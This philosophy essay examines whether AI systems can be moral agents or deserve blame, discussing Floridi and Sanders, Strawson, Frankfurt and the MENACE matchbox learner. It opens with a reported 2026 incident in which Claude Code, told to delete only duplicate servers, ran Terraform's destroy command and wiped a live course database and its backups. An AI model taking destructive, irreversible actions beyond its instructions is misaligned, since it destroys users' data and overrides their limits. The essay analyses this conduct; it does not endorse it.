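# Moral Responsibility and Goal-Directed Agency in AI Systems

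## Pursuing goals, causing harm and deserving blame

Moral responsibility is the relation to one's own conduct that makes praise or blame for it appropriate. Agency is a wider notion, the capacity to act at all. People easily confuse the two because the adults they deal with normally have both. But an AI program can work through a long task, choose its own steps and do serious damage on the way without necessarily deserving blame. Since the early 2000s philosophers have argued about whether something without a mind can be a moral agent, whether machines that learn cause harms for which nobody is responsible, and whether calling a machine responsible lets its makers escape blame.

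An ordinary example is an accident on 26 February 2026, which the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving a website onto Amazon's cloud servers with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's program that writes and runs code for its user. The move relied on Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud resources and records what exists in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of his existing servers and began making new ones. He stopped it and told Claude Code to find the duplicates and delete only those.

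While Claude Code worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder across for comparison. Claude Code unpacked the folder and swapped in the old state file, which listed the live servers of a course platform, DataTalks.Club. It then switched from its first method of deletion to Terraform's "destroy" command, with a message that this would be cleaner and simpler. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it run. The command removed the live database, which held two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the network around it and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

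We can ask whether Claude Code was pursuing a goal, whether it was the source of the harm, and whether it deserves blame. Grigorev blamed himself, saying, "This incident was my fault." He had put both projects on one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, against Claude Code's advice. But more than one party can be at fault, so his admission doesn't settle whether Claude Code also deserves blame.

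### What it takes to pursue a goal

Goal-directed agency is the capacity to select and adjust behaviour to bring about an outcome, whether or not the system understands or chose that outcome. Claude Code plainly had this capacity that evening, since it switched to another way of deleting the duplicates when the first failed. The definition concerns only behaviour. Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly counts as AI any computational system with "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals" and stays neutral on whether the system has mental properties.

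On the standard philosophical theory of action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out, a movement is an intentional action only if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is needed to rule out cases like Donald Davidson's climber, who intends to let go of the man hanging on his rope. The intention unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens and the man falls. Although the climber's intention caused the fall, he performed no action. Explaining what counts as "the right way" remains the theory's most persistent problem.

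Realists hold that beliefs and desires are real features of a system, so a program has them only if it contains internal states with the right content. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett treat talk of beliefs and desires as a useful way to describe any system whose behaviour it predicts well.

Suppose Claude Code did have intentions. On the standard theory, one event can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar does both, but means only to turn on the light. In the database case, Claude Code would likewise have meant to delete the duplicates, but not the homework it deleted in doing so. Even a realist who granted the program a mind would therefore still have to ask whether it was to blame for a deletion it did not intend.

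Barandiaran and colleagues, whose work the same entry discusses, give a stricter account of agency. They count bacteria as minimal agents because bacteria regulate their exchange with their surroundings to keep themselves alive. They deny that current artificial systems qualify, since these maintain no metabolism. That may well be the right test for whether a goal is a system's own, but it is a poor guide to harm, because a program can wipe a database just as thoroughly when its goal is not its own.

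Software engineers and philosophers use "agent" and "autonomy" differently, so a company that sells an "autonomous agent" is not making a claim about moral responsibility. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 philosophy papers on AI agents for readers in software engineering, begins by distinguishing the two uses of "agent". In engineering, it is a technical term for software that uses tools and carries out tasks with some independence, while in philosophy it involves intention and the mental causes of action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), computer scientists tend to use "autonomy" for performing complex tasks over long periods without a human in the loop, while moral philosophers use it for acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives.

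The actions of an agent in the engineer's sense still matter morally. Cheong and colleagues point out that a coding agent that adds a feature also determines how long the feature keeps users' data and whether personal details end up in logs. A developer then approves the change, perhaps without anyone having made those choices deliberately.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing compensation

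Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind, since it belongs to anything that helped bring an outcome about. In the February 2026 incident, that included Claude Code, Grigorev and, in a sense, a file on an old laptop. The "source" of a harm usually means the one cause whose own behaviour produced it. Claude Code can fairly be described this way, since it replaced the state file and ran the command. Some philosophers think this is enough for moral agency in a minimal sense, which implies nothing about mind or blame, provided the system is described at a suitable level of abstraction (a chosen set of observable features).

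Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it in the sense that matters for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch does meet them, but may not be blameworthy if there was no reason to expect the explosion.

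Legal responsibility is separate from moral responsibility. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces the separation to Kant, for whom legality concerns outward dealings between agents, whatever their motives, and morality concerns the motive itself. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and the law can impose it without moral blame. The clearest example is strict liability, or liability for a harm without proof of fault. In many places the owner of a dog that bites a stranger must pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner took every care. The victim must prove the bite and the injury, but not carelessness. The usual defence of such rules is that whoever keeps a risky thing for their own benefit should bear the losses it causes others. This defence is based on fair distribution and does not depend on the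 owner's character.

A legislature could therefore make companies pay for damage caused by their AI systems without anyone first deciding whether those systems have minds. Such a law would not settle who, if anyone, deserves blame, and some philosophers think that nobody does when certain machines cause harm (a "responsibility gap").

### Control and knowledge

A responsible agent is one who can properly be praised, blamed or punished for what they do. Philosophers usually name two conditions for being responsible for an action. The person must have had adequate control over it, and their state of knowledge must have been such that others can properly hold them to account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes these conditions as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. According to an earlier version of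 the encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility*, Aristotle already required that the act originate in the agent and that the agent be aware of what he or she is doing.

The control condition is the principle that a person is responsible only for what was suitably within that person's control. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 counterexample challenges the obvious reading of "suitably", which is that the person could have done otherwise. In the example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and is ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows any sign of not doing it. Jones shows no such sign and does it for his own reasons, so Black never interferes. Jones still seems responsible, even though he could not have done otherwise.

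Critics answer Frankfurt with a dilemma. If something guarantees in advance what Jones will do, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If nothing guarantees it, he could have done otherwise. Frankfurt later replied that making an action unavoidable is different from bringing it about, and that responsibility depends on the causes actually at work. If Frankfurt is right, "it only follows its programming" is a weaker argument against machine responsibility than it sounds, because a fixed output would not settle the question. One would still have to ask whether the system acts on reasons of its own.

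The knowledge condition is also disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether a blameworthy person must actually be aware that the conduct is wrong, or need only have been capable of noticing the features that make it wrong. Grigorev did not notice that Claude Code had unpacked the archive, so he has a decent excuse if blame requires actual awareness. But he could have noticed, which counts against him on the capacity view. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Claude Code can be set to ask permission before chosen actions, and that some programmers prefer to let it run with fewer checks, partly to save time. Grigorev's own explanation fits the capacity view. He said he had delegated steps that he should have reviewed, and "that removed the last safety layer".

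### Blame as resentment

Another approach to responsibility starts from what blame is. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, argued that the feelings people have towards each other in everyday life, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, are "reactive attitudes" that respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference others show in their actions. Someone whose hand is trodden on may be hurt just as much by an accident as by an act of contempt, but will feel a resentment at the contempt that they would not feel at the accident. Indignation is the same kind of response on someone else's behalf, and guilt is its counterpart in the wrongdoer. On this account, a responsible agent is someone towards whom these attitudes, and the demand for regard behind them, are appropriate.

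Two sorts of plea can head off resentment. "She didn't know" and "he was pushed" are excuses, which show that this particular injury involved no ill will but leave the person a fully responsible agent. "He's only a child" is an exemption, which rules out resenting the agent at all, at least for the time being. We can then take only what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we manage, treat, train or simply avoid the other party, and "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

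Grigorev's response to the accident fits the objective attitude almost exactly. He stopped Claude Code from executing Terraform commands or writing files, switched on deletion protection and began reviewing every plan himself. He also took the blame himself. Excusing Claude Code on the grounds that it did not know what the old state file described would only make sense if it could have been at fault in the first place.

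People also get angry at printers, and the fact that they have such attitudes doesn't show that they should. Strawson anticipated this objection and replied that the general framework of these attitudes comes with human society and needs no outside justification, though criticism within the framework is always possible. His reply works better for humans than for AI, because existing practice has not settled whether to admit a new kind of member.

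According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moritz Schlick proposed a forward-looking account of moral responsibility in 1930, on which the responsible party is whoever punishment or reward can usefully influence. Read literally, this would make many machines responsible, because developers routinely shape a model's behaviour by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. R. Jay Wallace criticised a later theory of this type on the grounds that blame is directed at an individual for past wrongdoing, whereas it can be useful to influence anyone. The machine case seems to strengthen this objection, because an engineer who retrains a spam filter does not suppose that it wronged anyone.

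### Five comparisons

| | Does it pursue goals? | Can it be the source of a harm? | Can it deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed: yes on behaviour alone, no if goals require beliefs and desires | Yes, as a cause | No |
| Rescue dog | Yes, though whether it has beliefs is disputed | Yes | No, on the usual view |
| Toddler | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| Company | Disputed: the company itself, or only its members | Disputed in the same way | Disputed morally; the law can make it pay |
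| Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless excused or exempt |

The "no" entries in the last column follow what Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, calls the standard conception of a moral agent, which is fuller than the minimal one above. Such an agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, is expected by others to do so, and is responsible for its actions. Brey concludes that only rational adults qualify. A dog that picks its way through rubble and brings a slab down on someone has pursued a goal and caused an injury, but the sensible response is more training rather than blame. Davidson denied that dogs have beliefs because he thought belief requires language, but even if he was wrong, the dog would not deserve blame.

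Unlike the dog, the toddler is growing into someone who can hold and receive the full range of reactive attitudes. For this reason, Strawson observed, parents can take neither those attitudes nor the objective attitude in a pure form: "Rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances." Similarly, children have legal personhood, as Fourie notes, and so can hold rights and duties, but they generally cannot enter into contracts or answer for their acts as adults do.

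The company is the hard case. In law it owns property, makes contracts and faces lawsuits in its own name. Fourie traces a debate over several decades about whether it also acts in the morally relevant sense. Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for reaching decisions, turns the intentions and acts of many individuals into a decision of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, that only they have conscious minds in which intentions literally reside, and that a company has only "as if" intentions.

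Christian List, in a more recent defence of group agency, defines an agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and acts on both representations. List thinks nobody can make sense of how firms, courts and states behave without treating them as agents in this sense. The definition does not mention consciousness, and in his view electronic hardware could satisfy it as well as a brain or an organisation could. Velasquez's objection would apply unchanged to such a computer.

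## The matchbox machine and the hospital agents: moral agency without a mind

Velasquez's objection assumes that a moral agent must have a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004) disagree, arguing in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that a computer program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call the part of ethics that deals with such agents "mind-less morality". Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, has kept revising the argument on his own, and critics were still replying to it in 2026.

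The argument grew partly out of an imbalance in ethics. Philosophers distinguish moral agents, who can do good or evil, from moral patients, who can have good or evil done to them. Kant and many Christian ethicists put the same beings in both classes. Since the 1960s environmental philosophers have greatly enlarged the class of patients, but the class of agents has hardly grown, except that some philosophers now include companies. The argument also had a practical motive. Teams write software, managers change the specifications, some components are of uncertain origin, and other programs may generate part of the code. Floridi thinks this means we can't always find a human individual behind a bad outcome.

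### Levels of abstraction

Two people who disagree about whether something is an agent may be looking at different features of it. To guard against this, Floridi and Sanders ask everyone to state in advance which features they are considering. Their companion paper, *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004), defines an observable as a variable with a fixed set of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For a traffic light in Rome, the observable "colour" might have the values red, amber and green. In Oxford, where red and amber show together for part of the cycle, it needs a fourth value. Someone building a traffic light would use wavelength instead.

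A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. A wine taster's level includes colour, sweetness and acidity, while a buyer's includes maker, region, vintage and price. Both are legitimate, though the buyer's is no help in judging the taste. A "lower" level has more detail than a "higher" one.

Leaving out detail can make an orderly system look random. Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a chess game and seeing only which column each piece is in, not which row. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and captures seem to happen by chance. Chess has no randomness, but the game looks almost random until the rows are visible too.

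At any level, a system's state is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition takes it from one state to another. A transition is external if it involves input or output, and internal otherwise. Whether a transition is internal or external also depends on the level. Someone who can observe a car's speed, but not the accelerator or the fuel, would have to treat its acceleration as internal.

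With these terms Floridi and Sanders set three criteria for being an agent at a given level:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without a direct stimulus, which means that it can make internal transitions.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change its transition rules, the rules by which it moves from one state to the next.

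"Autonomy" here means much less than it does in moral philosophy, and less even than it does in engineering. A rock watched for ten seconds from ten metres away meets none of the criteria, but over a long enough period it is interactive, because it erodes, and it absorbs the sun's heat by day and releases it at night.

### The matchboxes

The paper's main example is MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie described in 1961. Michie built it from about 300 matchboxes, one for each position in which MENACE might have to move, with symmetrical positions counted once. Each box holds coloured beads, and each colour stands for a legal move.

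To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, takes out a bead at random and plays the move it stands for. The opponent replies, and the operator goes to the box for the new position. MENACE makes at most five moves in a game. If MENACE wins, the operator replaces each bead taken out during the game with four of the same colour. If the game is a draw, the operator replaces each with two, and if MENACE loses, the operator removes them.

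The three distinct openings on an empty board are the centre, a corner and an edge. Suppose the first box holds two beads for each, so the chance of opening in the centre is 2/6, or 33%. If MENACE opens in the centre and wins, the centre bead it drew is replaced with four. The box then holds five centre beads out of nine, and the chance of opening in the centre next time is 5/9, or 56%. A draw would instead have made it 3/7 (43%), and a loss 1/5 (20%). A second win from the centre would raise it to 8/12 (67%). The first win also lowers the chance of a corner opening from 33% to 22%, although MENACE has never tried a corner. After enough games, the beads for losing moves run out and MENACE stops losing.

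Whether MENACE is an agent depends on what the observer can see:

| What the observer can see | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | An agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A tournament of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone watching a single game sees MENACE receive moves and reply to them. The replies don't follow from the board alone, and Floridi and Sanders count this as autonomy. This is generous, because apart from its opening move, MENACE moves only after its opponent has moved. The observer can't tell from one game whether MENACE would have played differently after more experience. Over a tournament its results improve, and ordinary statistics would show that the way it picks its moves has changed, which makes it adaptable and therefore an agent.

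An observer who can also look into the boxes and read the instructions sees that the rule never changes. The rule is to draw a bead from the right box and, at the end of the game, add or remove beads according to the result. The apparent change of rule was a change in the number of beads, which is part of MENACE's state. The draw is still random, but MENACE isn't adaptable at this level, so it isn't an agent.

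Floridi and Sanders also remark that if a system stores its transition rules in its internal state, where an observer can see them, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. This fits awkwardly with MENACE, which stops counting as adaptable when an observer can see its stored rules. Perhaps the difference is that MENACE's observer can also read the fixed instructions for changing the beads. If so, no learning program will count as an agent for an observer who knows exactly how it learns.

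They accept this, and think the tournament is the better model for most modern software. Users of early programs could read the code, but companies that sell software now mostly keep the code to themselves, so most users know a program only by what it does.

### The hospital

Suppose we watch a hospital through a security camera, at a level that includes the three criteria. We see two figures, H and W, one of which is a human and the other a machine. Both record patients' conditions, use old and new information to adjust the room temperature, and revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. Then H kills a patient and W cures one.

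Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of such an action. By this definition, H and W are both moral agents, and the viewer can't tell which is which. Anyone who wants to count only the human as a moral agent must point to a difference the camera didn't show. The definition deliberately takes no side on whether we should judge actions by their results or by the intentions behind them.

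Claude Code would qualify too, at least judging by what Grigorev could see on the evening of the database accident. It exchanged messages with him, went through several steps without a fresh instruction for each, and changed its method when the first one failed. A user can't easily tell whether a change of method is a change of rule or only a change of state, but Floridi and Sanders think we should describe such software from the user's side. Deleting years of students' work can clearly do harm. Claude Code was therefore a moral agent in this minimal sense, but that does not establish whether it deserved blame.

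The definition may count too many things as agents. According to *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, a swinging pendulum appears autonomous to an observer who ignores gravity and air resistance. It appears adaptive when the observer takes air resistance into account, and interactive when the observer also notices its whistling sound. If the pendulum still counts as autonomous by then, it is an agent, and one heavy enough to knock somebody down would be a moral agent. *From AI to Octopi and Back*, a forthcoming paper, raises a similar problem with octopus tentacles, which meet all three criteria, although the paper denies that they are agents. Floridi himself thinks that most things aren't agents at any level of abstraction, and that it would be absurd to discuss the accountability of a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. This is surely right, but it doesn't follow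 from the three criteria unless we also have some way to rule out silly levels of abstraction.

### Goals, intentions and freedom

One objection is that the camera left out goals, and that an artificial agent has none. Floridi and Sanders answer that we could easily add goal-directed behaviour to the list of observables, but H and W would both show it, so we still wouldn't know which was human. They prefer to leave goals off the list because they also want to discuss the moral effects of groups and institutions, including effects that arise from many separate actions and that nobody intended.

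If the human and the machine both pursue goals but we would blame only the human, the reason must be something about the human other than pursuing goals.

Critics have questioned whether the machine's goals are real. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency, and argue that present AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". But a nurse also works towards objectives set by someone else, and the nurse clearly has goals. Their argument probably depends more on another claim, that AI systems lack the critical self-reflection that full autonomy requires. That is a plausible difference between H and W, but it concerns how an agent relates to its goals, not whether it has any.

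*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), which sorts AI systems by how agentic they are, also calls it odd to leave goals out, because people typically design these systems to meet objectives. It keeps the three criteria and adds a fourth, "normativity", drawing on work on minimal agency that includes goal-directed behaviour. Floridi and Sanders could accept this addition without giving up any of their own view, if behaviour is enough to satisfy it.

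Another view is that a moral agent must have intentions. It must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it, not just behave as if it had a goal. Floridi and Sanders reply that intentional states are nice to have but unnecessary. We have no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states, but we can agree on their observable behavior. Intentions become relevant later, when we already know who did what and want to know whether they were responsible for it. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their effects on welfare, could treat people as moral agents even under a description that left out their thoughts and feelings.

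Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, object that being hard to detect does not make a property unimportant. Nobody feels another person's pain directly, yet pain is central to our moral judgements. This seems to decisively answer the point about access, but it weakens the claim about two stages much less, because Floridi and Sanders agree that intentions matter once the question is responsibility.

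Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri base a deeper objection on the standard theory of action, which holds that a system without mental states behaves but doesn't act. An AI system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients may have important moral effects, but in their view it only processes information and has no grasp of justice or harm. If the standard theory is correct, the hospital argument fails at the start, because the definition of a moral agent refers to "actions" and the machine performs none. Floridi has to mean something weaker by "action", roughly a change that an agent brings about in its surroundings. He can use the word that way, but such a moral agent still doesn't act in his critics' sense.

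Floridi and Sanders's least convincing reply is to the objection that artificial agents aren't free. They say these agents are already free in the sense that they aren't deterministic. On their view, an agent would have acted differently if it had chosen differently, and it could have chosen differently because it takes in information and meets the three criteria. But the chess game seen by columns looks undetermined too, and only because the viewer can't see the rows. MENACE's draws are random, but so is a roulette wheel, and we don't think a roulette wheel chooses. Floridi and Sanders could have said more simply that causing good or evil doesn't require freedom, which is all their definition needs.

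### The rescue dog and Oedipus

Floridi and Sanders think the only objection with real force is that we can't hold an artificial agent responsible for what it does. They concede that praising or blaming such an agent would be ridiculous, like scolding a phone app. They distinguish two reasons for not holding an agent responsible. Doing so may be unfair, because the agent lacked information or had no alternative, or it may make no sense for an agent of that kind. These reasons correspond closely to Strawson's excuses and exemptions. The objector relies on the second, concluding that a machine isn't a moral agent because it is exempt from responsibility.

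They reject the conclusion because it runs together two tasks, identifying the source of a good or evil action and judging whether that source deserves praise or blame. Floridi marks the difference with a special use of the word "accountable". An agent is accountable in Floridi's sense for something if it is the source of it and the thing is morally good or bad. To be responsible as well, the agent needs the right mental states. (In ordinary English an accountable person is someone who has to answer for things, and he doesn't mean that.)

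A search-and-rescue dog finds a person buried under rubble. The dog treats the search as a game, and we can't hold it morally responsible for the rescue, however much we praise it. But it did find the person, which was good. Floridi and Sanders conclude that the dog is a moral agent, accountable in Floridi's sense but not morally responsible.

Their human example is Oedipus, who tried not to kill his father and didn't mean to marry his mother, but did both. We would not hold him responsible for these acts, yet he remains the source of the evil. Floridi sees this combination as the essence of tragedy.

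The two examples support different conclusions. Oedipus has an excuse because he didn't know who the man on the road was, but he could understand what killing a father means, and he reacted to the truth with the horror of someone who can be responsible for things. So his case shows that a responsible agent can be the source of an evil without being responsible for that particular evil. But to cover W or H, whichever is the machine, the argument needs an example of a moral agent that lacks every capacity for responsibility. Only the dog comes close, and a critic can describe it instead as an animal that did some good without being a moral agent.

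Floridi and Sanders also give the example of parents who judge the conduct of children too young to be responsible. A parent may say "that was unkind" to a two-year-old, which shows that moral evaluation can come before responsibility. But as Strawson observed, parents say such things partly to raise someone who will one day be responsible, and nobody hopes that a mail filter will become responsible.

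### When is a mail filter good?

Floridi and Sanders also define morally good and evil artificial agents, using a threshold function that takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns another value. People agree on a tolerance in advance. An agent is good if the function's value never exceeds the tolerance, and evil if at least one of the agent's actions pushes the value above it. For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients, the function could be the difference between how well the patients are and how well they ought to be.

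Some email filters learn which messages their owners want. In an earlier paper, from 2001, the two authors counted such a filter's action as bad if it misfiled even one message. They now find it more realistic to allow a fixed percentage of errors, since a filter needs time to learn. For example, a filter with a 1% tolerance might receive 1,500 wanted messages and 500 junk messages. If it blocks 6 wanted messages and lets 12 junk messages through, it makes 18 errors in 2,000, or 0.9%, and is morally good. If it made 22 errors, or 1.1%, it would be evil.

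Requiring that the value never exceed the tolerance causes trouble if we apply it from the first message. One mistake among the first 99 messages puts the error rate above 1%, so a filter that misfiled its tenth message would count as evil however well it did afterwards. To avoid this, somebody has to decide whether to exempt an initial learning period, as Floridi and Sanders do for MENACE, or to count only the latest 2,000 messages.

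Someone also has to decide what counts as an error and how much weight each error gets. The calculation above counts a lost job offer and an unwanted advertisement equally. If we count each lost message ten times, the score becomes (6 × 10 + 12)/2,000, or 3.6%, and the filter is classed as evil even though its record hasn't changed.

Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that human beings set the tolerance by exercising ethical judgement. Whether the filter stays within it is still a matter of fact, just as it is a matter of fact whether a glass of water exceeds the lead limit that people have set. We also hold people to standards they didn't choose, but a person can ask whether a standard is fair, and can keep to it because it is right or break it because it is wrong, while the filter can only meet it or fail to. Calling the filter morally good therefore seems to mean that it meets a specification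 which people wrote with moral concerns in mind. This is useful to know, but the credit for any moral insight belongs to whoever chose the 1%.

"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" uses the word "unethical" broadly. It describes a company selling a computer game that uses something like MENACE as the automated opponent. By the paper's account, the software behaves unethically if it still loses after a reasonable learning period, because players would then win too easily and the game might fail on the market. Most people would call that a bad product rather than unethical behavior.

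### Censure without punishment

Floridi and Sanders propose three degrees of censure for evil artificial agents, by analogy with how societies deal with human offenders. The mildest is to monitor and modify the agent, which amounts to maintenance. A stronger one is to move it to a disconnected part of cyberspace, and the strongest is to delete it without a backup. They note that antivirus programs already offer much the same choices for infected files. They also reviewed the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, and found that all 16 guidelines for ethical behaviour could apply to software except the duty to improve public understanding of computing.

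These measures aren't punishment, and Floridi and Sanders don't claim that they are. Building higher banks to stop a river from flooding doesn't punish the river. But Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call the proposed measures "simply take-downs" and warn that people who mistake them for punishment may believe they have dealt with the responsible party when they have only switched something off. A public office relies on officials who respond to the prospect of a penalty because they care about losing their rank, income or liberty. An AI system could be built to respond to penalties too, but its developers, its operators or an intruder could just as easily remove that response.

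That is a fair warning about how people might misread the proposal, but a weaker objection to the proposal itself. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge that the proposal's practical structure doesn't contradict their own. On both accounts, humans monitor and control the artificial agents, which can't take responsibility themselves.

### What the designer can see

The choice of level of abstraction has drawn more criticism than any other part of the theory. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) accept levels of abstraction but use them to argue against Floridi and Sanders. They compare what a program's user can observe with what its designer can observe. In their model, a table controls the artificial agent, and the table may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable.

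If the table is unmodifiable, a user might take the program for a person, but the designer could not, because the designer can see that everything it does comes from entries that will never change. Grodzinsky and colleagues conclude that such a program isn't a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. They then consider a program with a fully modifiable table, capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*", where the asterisks mark the machine versions of these capacities. They argue that even if this program meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions, its designer retains strong moral responsibility. MENACE seems to fall between the two, because play changes the contents of its boxes but can't change the rule for adding beads.

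Their argument about the unmodifiable table has an awkward implication for human beings. Suppose scientists could one day observe everything in a person's brain and found that it followed fixed rules. At that level of description, the person would no longer be adaptable and so would not meet the three criteria for agency. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether such a description of a human being is possible. If it is, people would lose their agency under close inspection just as machines do, although we can already inspect the machines.

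Floridi's general reply to such worries is that we can rank levels by how well they serve a purpose, for instance by how informative or coherent the resulting description is, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. A taster's level is better than a buyer's for judging wine. Users normally can't see the code of the software they deal with, so a level that leaves out the code suits the question of how that software behaves towards them.

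This is a good reply to the charge that any level is acceptable, but it concedes most of Grodzinsky and colleagues' argument. The user's level is enough for deciding which program to disconnect from a hospital network. To decide who is to blame for the program, we need to know who wrote the table, what they could have foreseen and whether they tested it, and the user's level contains none of that. So by Floridi's own standard, the designer's level is better for questions of responsibility. He could agree, since he never said that the program was responsible, and he says that those who create artificial agents have a special responsibility for them.

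Other critics doubt that purposes can settle whether something is a moral agent. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012) denies that any level of abstraction is the natural one, and finds the level used in the hospital example too artificial and simple to capture morality. As Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report, Johnson and Miller argued in 2008 that morality already has its own level, with its own concepts and criteria, so switching levels to count machines as moral agents assumes what it ought to prove. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think Floridi slips from "at some level this system counts as a moral agent" to "this system really is a moral agent". Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker, for example, doesn't give it a mind.

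The charge of a slip is correct if Floridi's conclusion is about what the machine is in itself. He would deny that it is, because on his view nothing is an agent except at some level of abstraction. That view is consistent but has odd results. If a company published its software's source code, the program would no longer be an agent to someone reading the code, even though it ran exactly as before. This is acceptable if "agent" describes how a system looks from a certain position, but harder to accept if being a moral agent is supposed to give the system some standing of its own.

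### More than a source of harm?

Floridi and Sanders use "moral agent" to mean something interactive, autonomous and adaptable whose effects can be morally good or bad. They don't count an earthquake as an agent, though it is a source of harm. We might say "adaptive source of good or harm" instead. H, W and the rescue dog all fit that description, and almost nobody would object to saying so, which suggests that a good part of the dispute is about words.

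Several critics have in effect proposed other terms. Brey uses "moral factors" for the components of a social or technical arrangement that have moral implications, as an alternative to treating artefacts as moral agents. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri speak of a "moral role". A device that reminds a driver to fasten the seat belt has one because it improves the outcome, but nobody needs to call it a moral agent. Schmitz and Bryson describe the issue as "unquestionably a matter of definition" and see little value in calling flies moral agents, or in saying that somebody who swats a fly is holding it responsible. The point about responsibility does not apply to Floridi and Sanders, who attribute none to machines, but the point about flies does, since a fly is probably interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and can certainly spread disease.

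Engineers and philosophers use "agent" in different senses, which adds to the confusion. Facal (2026) describes the tension between the two senses in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the report of a symposium on AI and philosophy. Floridi and Sanders in effect add "moral" to the computing sense, and a philosopher will naturally read "moral agent" as a larger claim than they make. Müller sees a general difficulty of this sort in machine ethics. Weak versions reduce "having an ethics" to something that involves no reflection and perhaps no action, which we wouldn't normally think sufficient, while strong versions may describe machines that don't yet exist.

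Some of the disagreement is about more than words, though. Whether behaviour without mental states can be action is a real question about action, and people also disagree about the practical effects of calling a program an agent. Floridi hopes that the label will let us deal with a harmful program without first having to find a guilty human. His critics fear that it will help the program's makers avoid blame, a charge that he answers and for which Volkswagen's emissions software is a test case. The benefits that Floridi describes are real, but they don't seem to depend on the word "agent", since engineers can disconnect a faulty program, and regulators can ban it, simply because it is dangerous.

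### Agency without intelligence

More recently, Floridi has applied the idea to AI as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, summarises his view that AI systems act effectively, solve problems and have serious consequences without understanding or intention. On this view, engineers have separated successful agency from intelligence. He suggests asking what kind of agents these systems are and what their presence requires of us, instead of debating whether AI "really" thinks. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, he regards "artificial agency" as the more accurate name for the technology. His next book is to be titled *Artificial Agency*.

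Floridi explains the success of these systems partly by what he calls enveloping, which means arranging the surroundings to suit the machine. A dishwasher works because it operates inside a closed box with racks and jets in the right places. Washing dishes at a sink would be much harder for a robot. He thinks people are similarly reshaping more and more of the world so that AI can work in it.

In an interview with Public Seminar (2025), Floridi used the dishwasher to make a different point. A visitor who finds clean dishes in the kitchen can't tell from them how they were washed, or whether Floridi or the machine washed them. He also imagined a person and an AI system on opposite sides of a transparent screen, putting together a million-piece jigsaw of Raphael's *The School of Athens*. On the system's side all the pieces are white, and it matches them by shape alone. As the picture emerges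 on the other side, the person is tempted to think that the system understands it.

The jigsaw illustrates Floridi's view of AI but doesn't prove it, because he has stipulated that the pieces are white. If, as the dishwasher argument holds, we can't infer a process from its result, then an AI system's success at a hard task can't show either that it understands what it is doing or that it doesn't. Floridi relies on the philosopher John Searle for the claim that it doesn't. Searle argued that computers manipulate symbols according to rules and have no access to what the symbols mean. Many people find that argument persuasive, but it is disputed and separate from the dishwasher argument.

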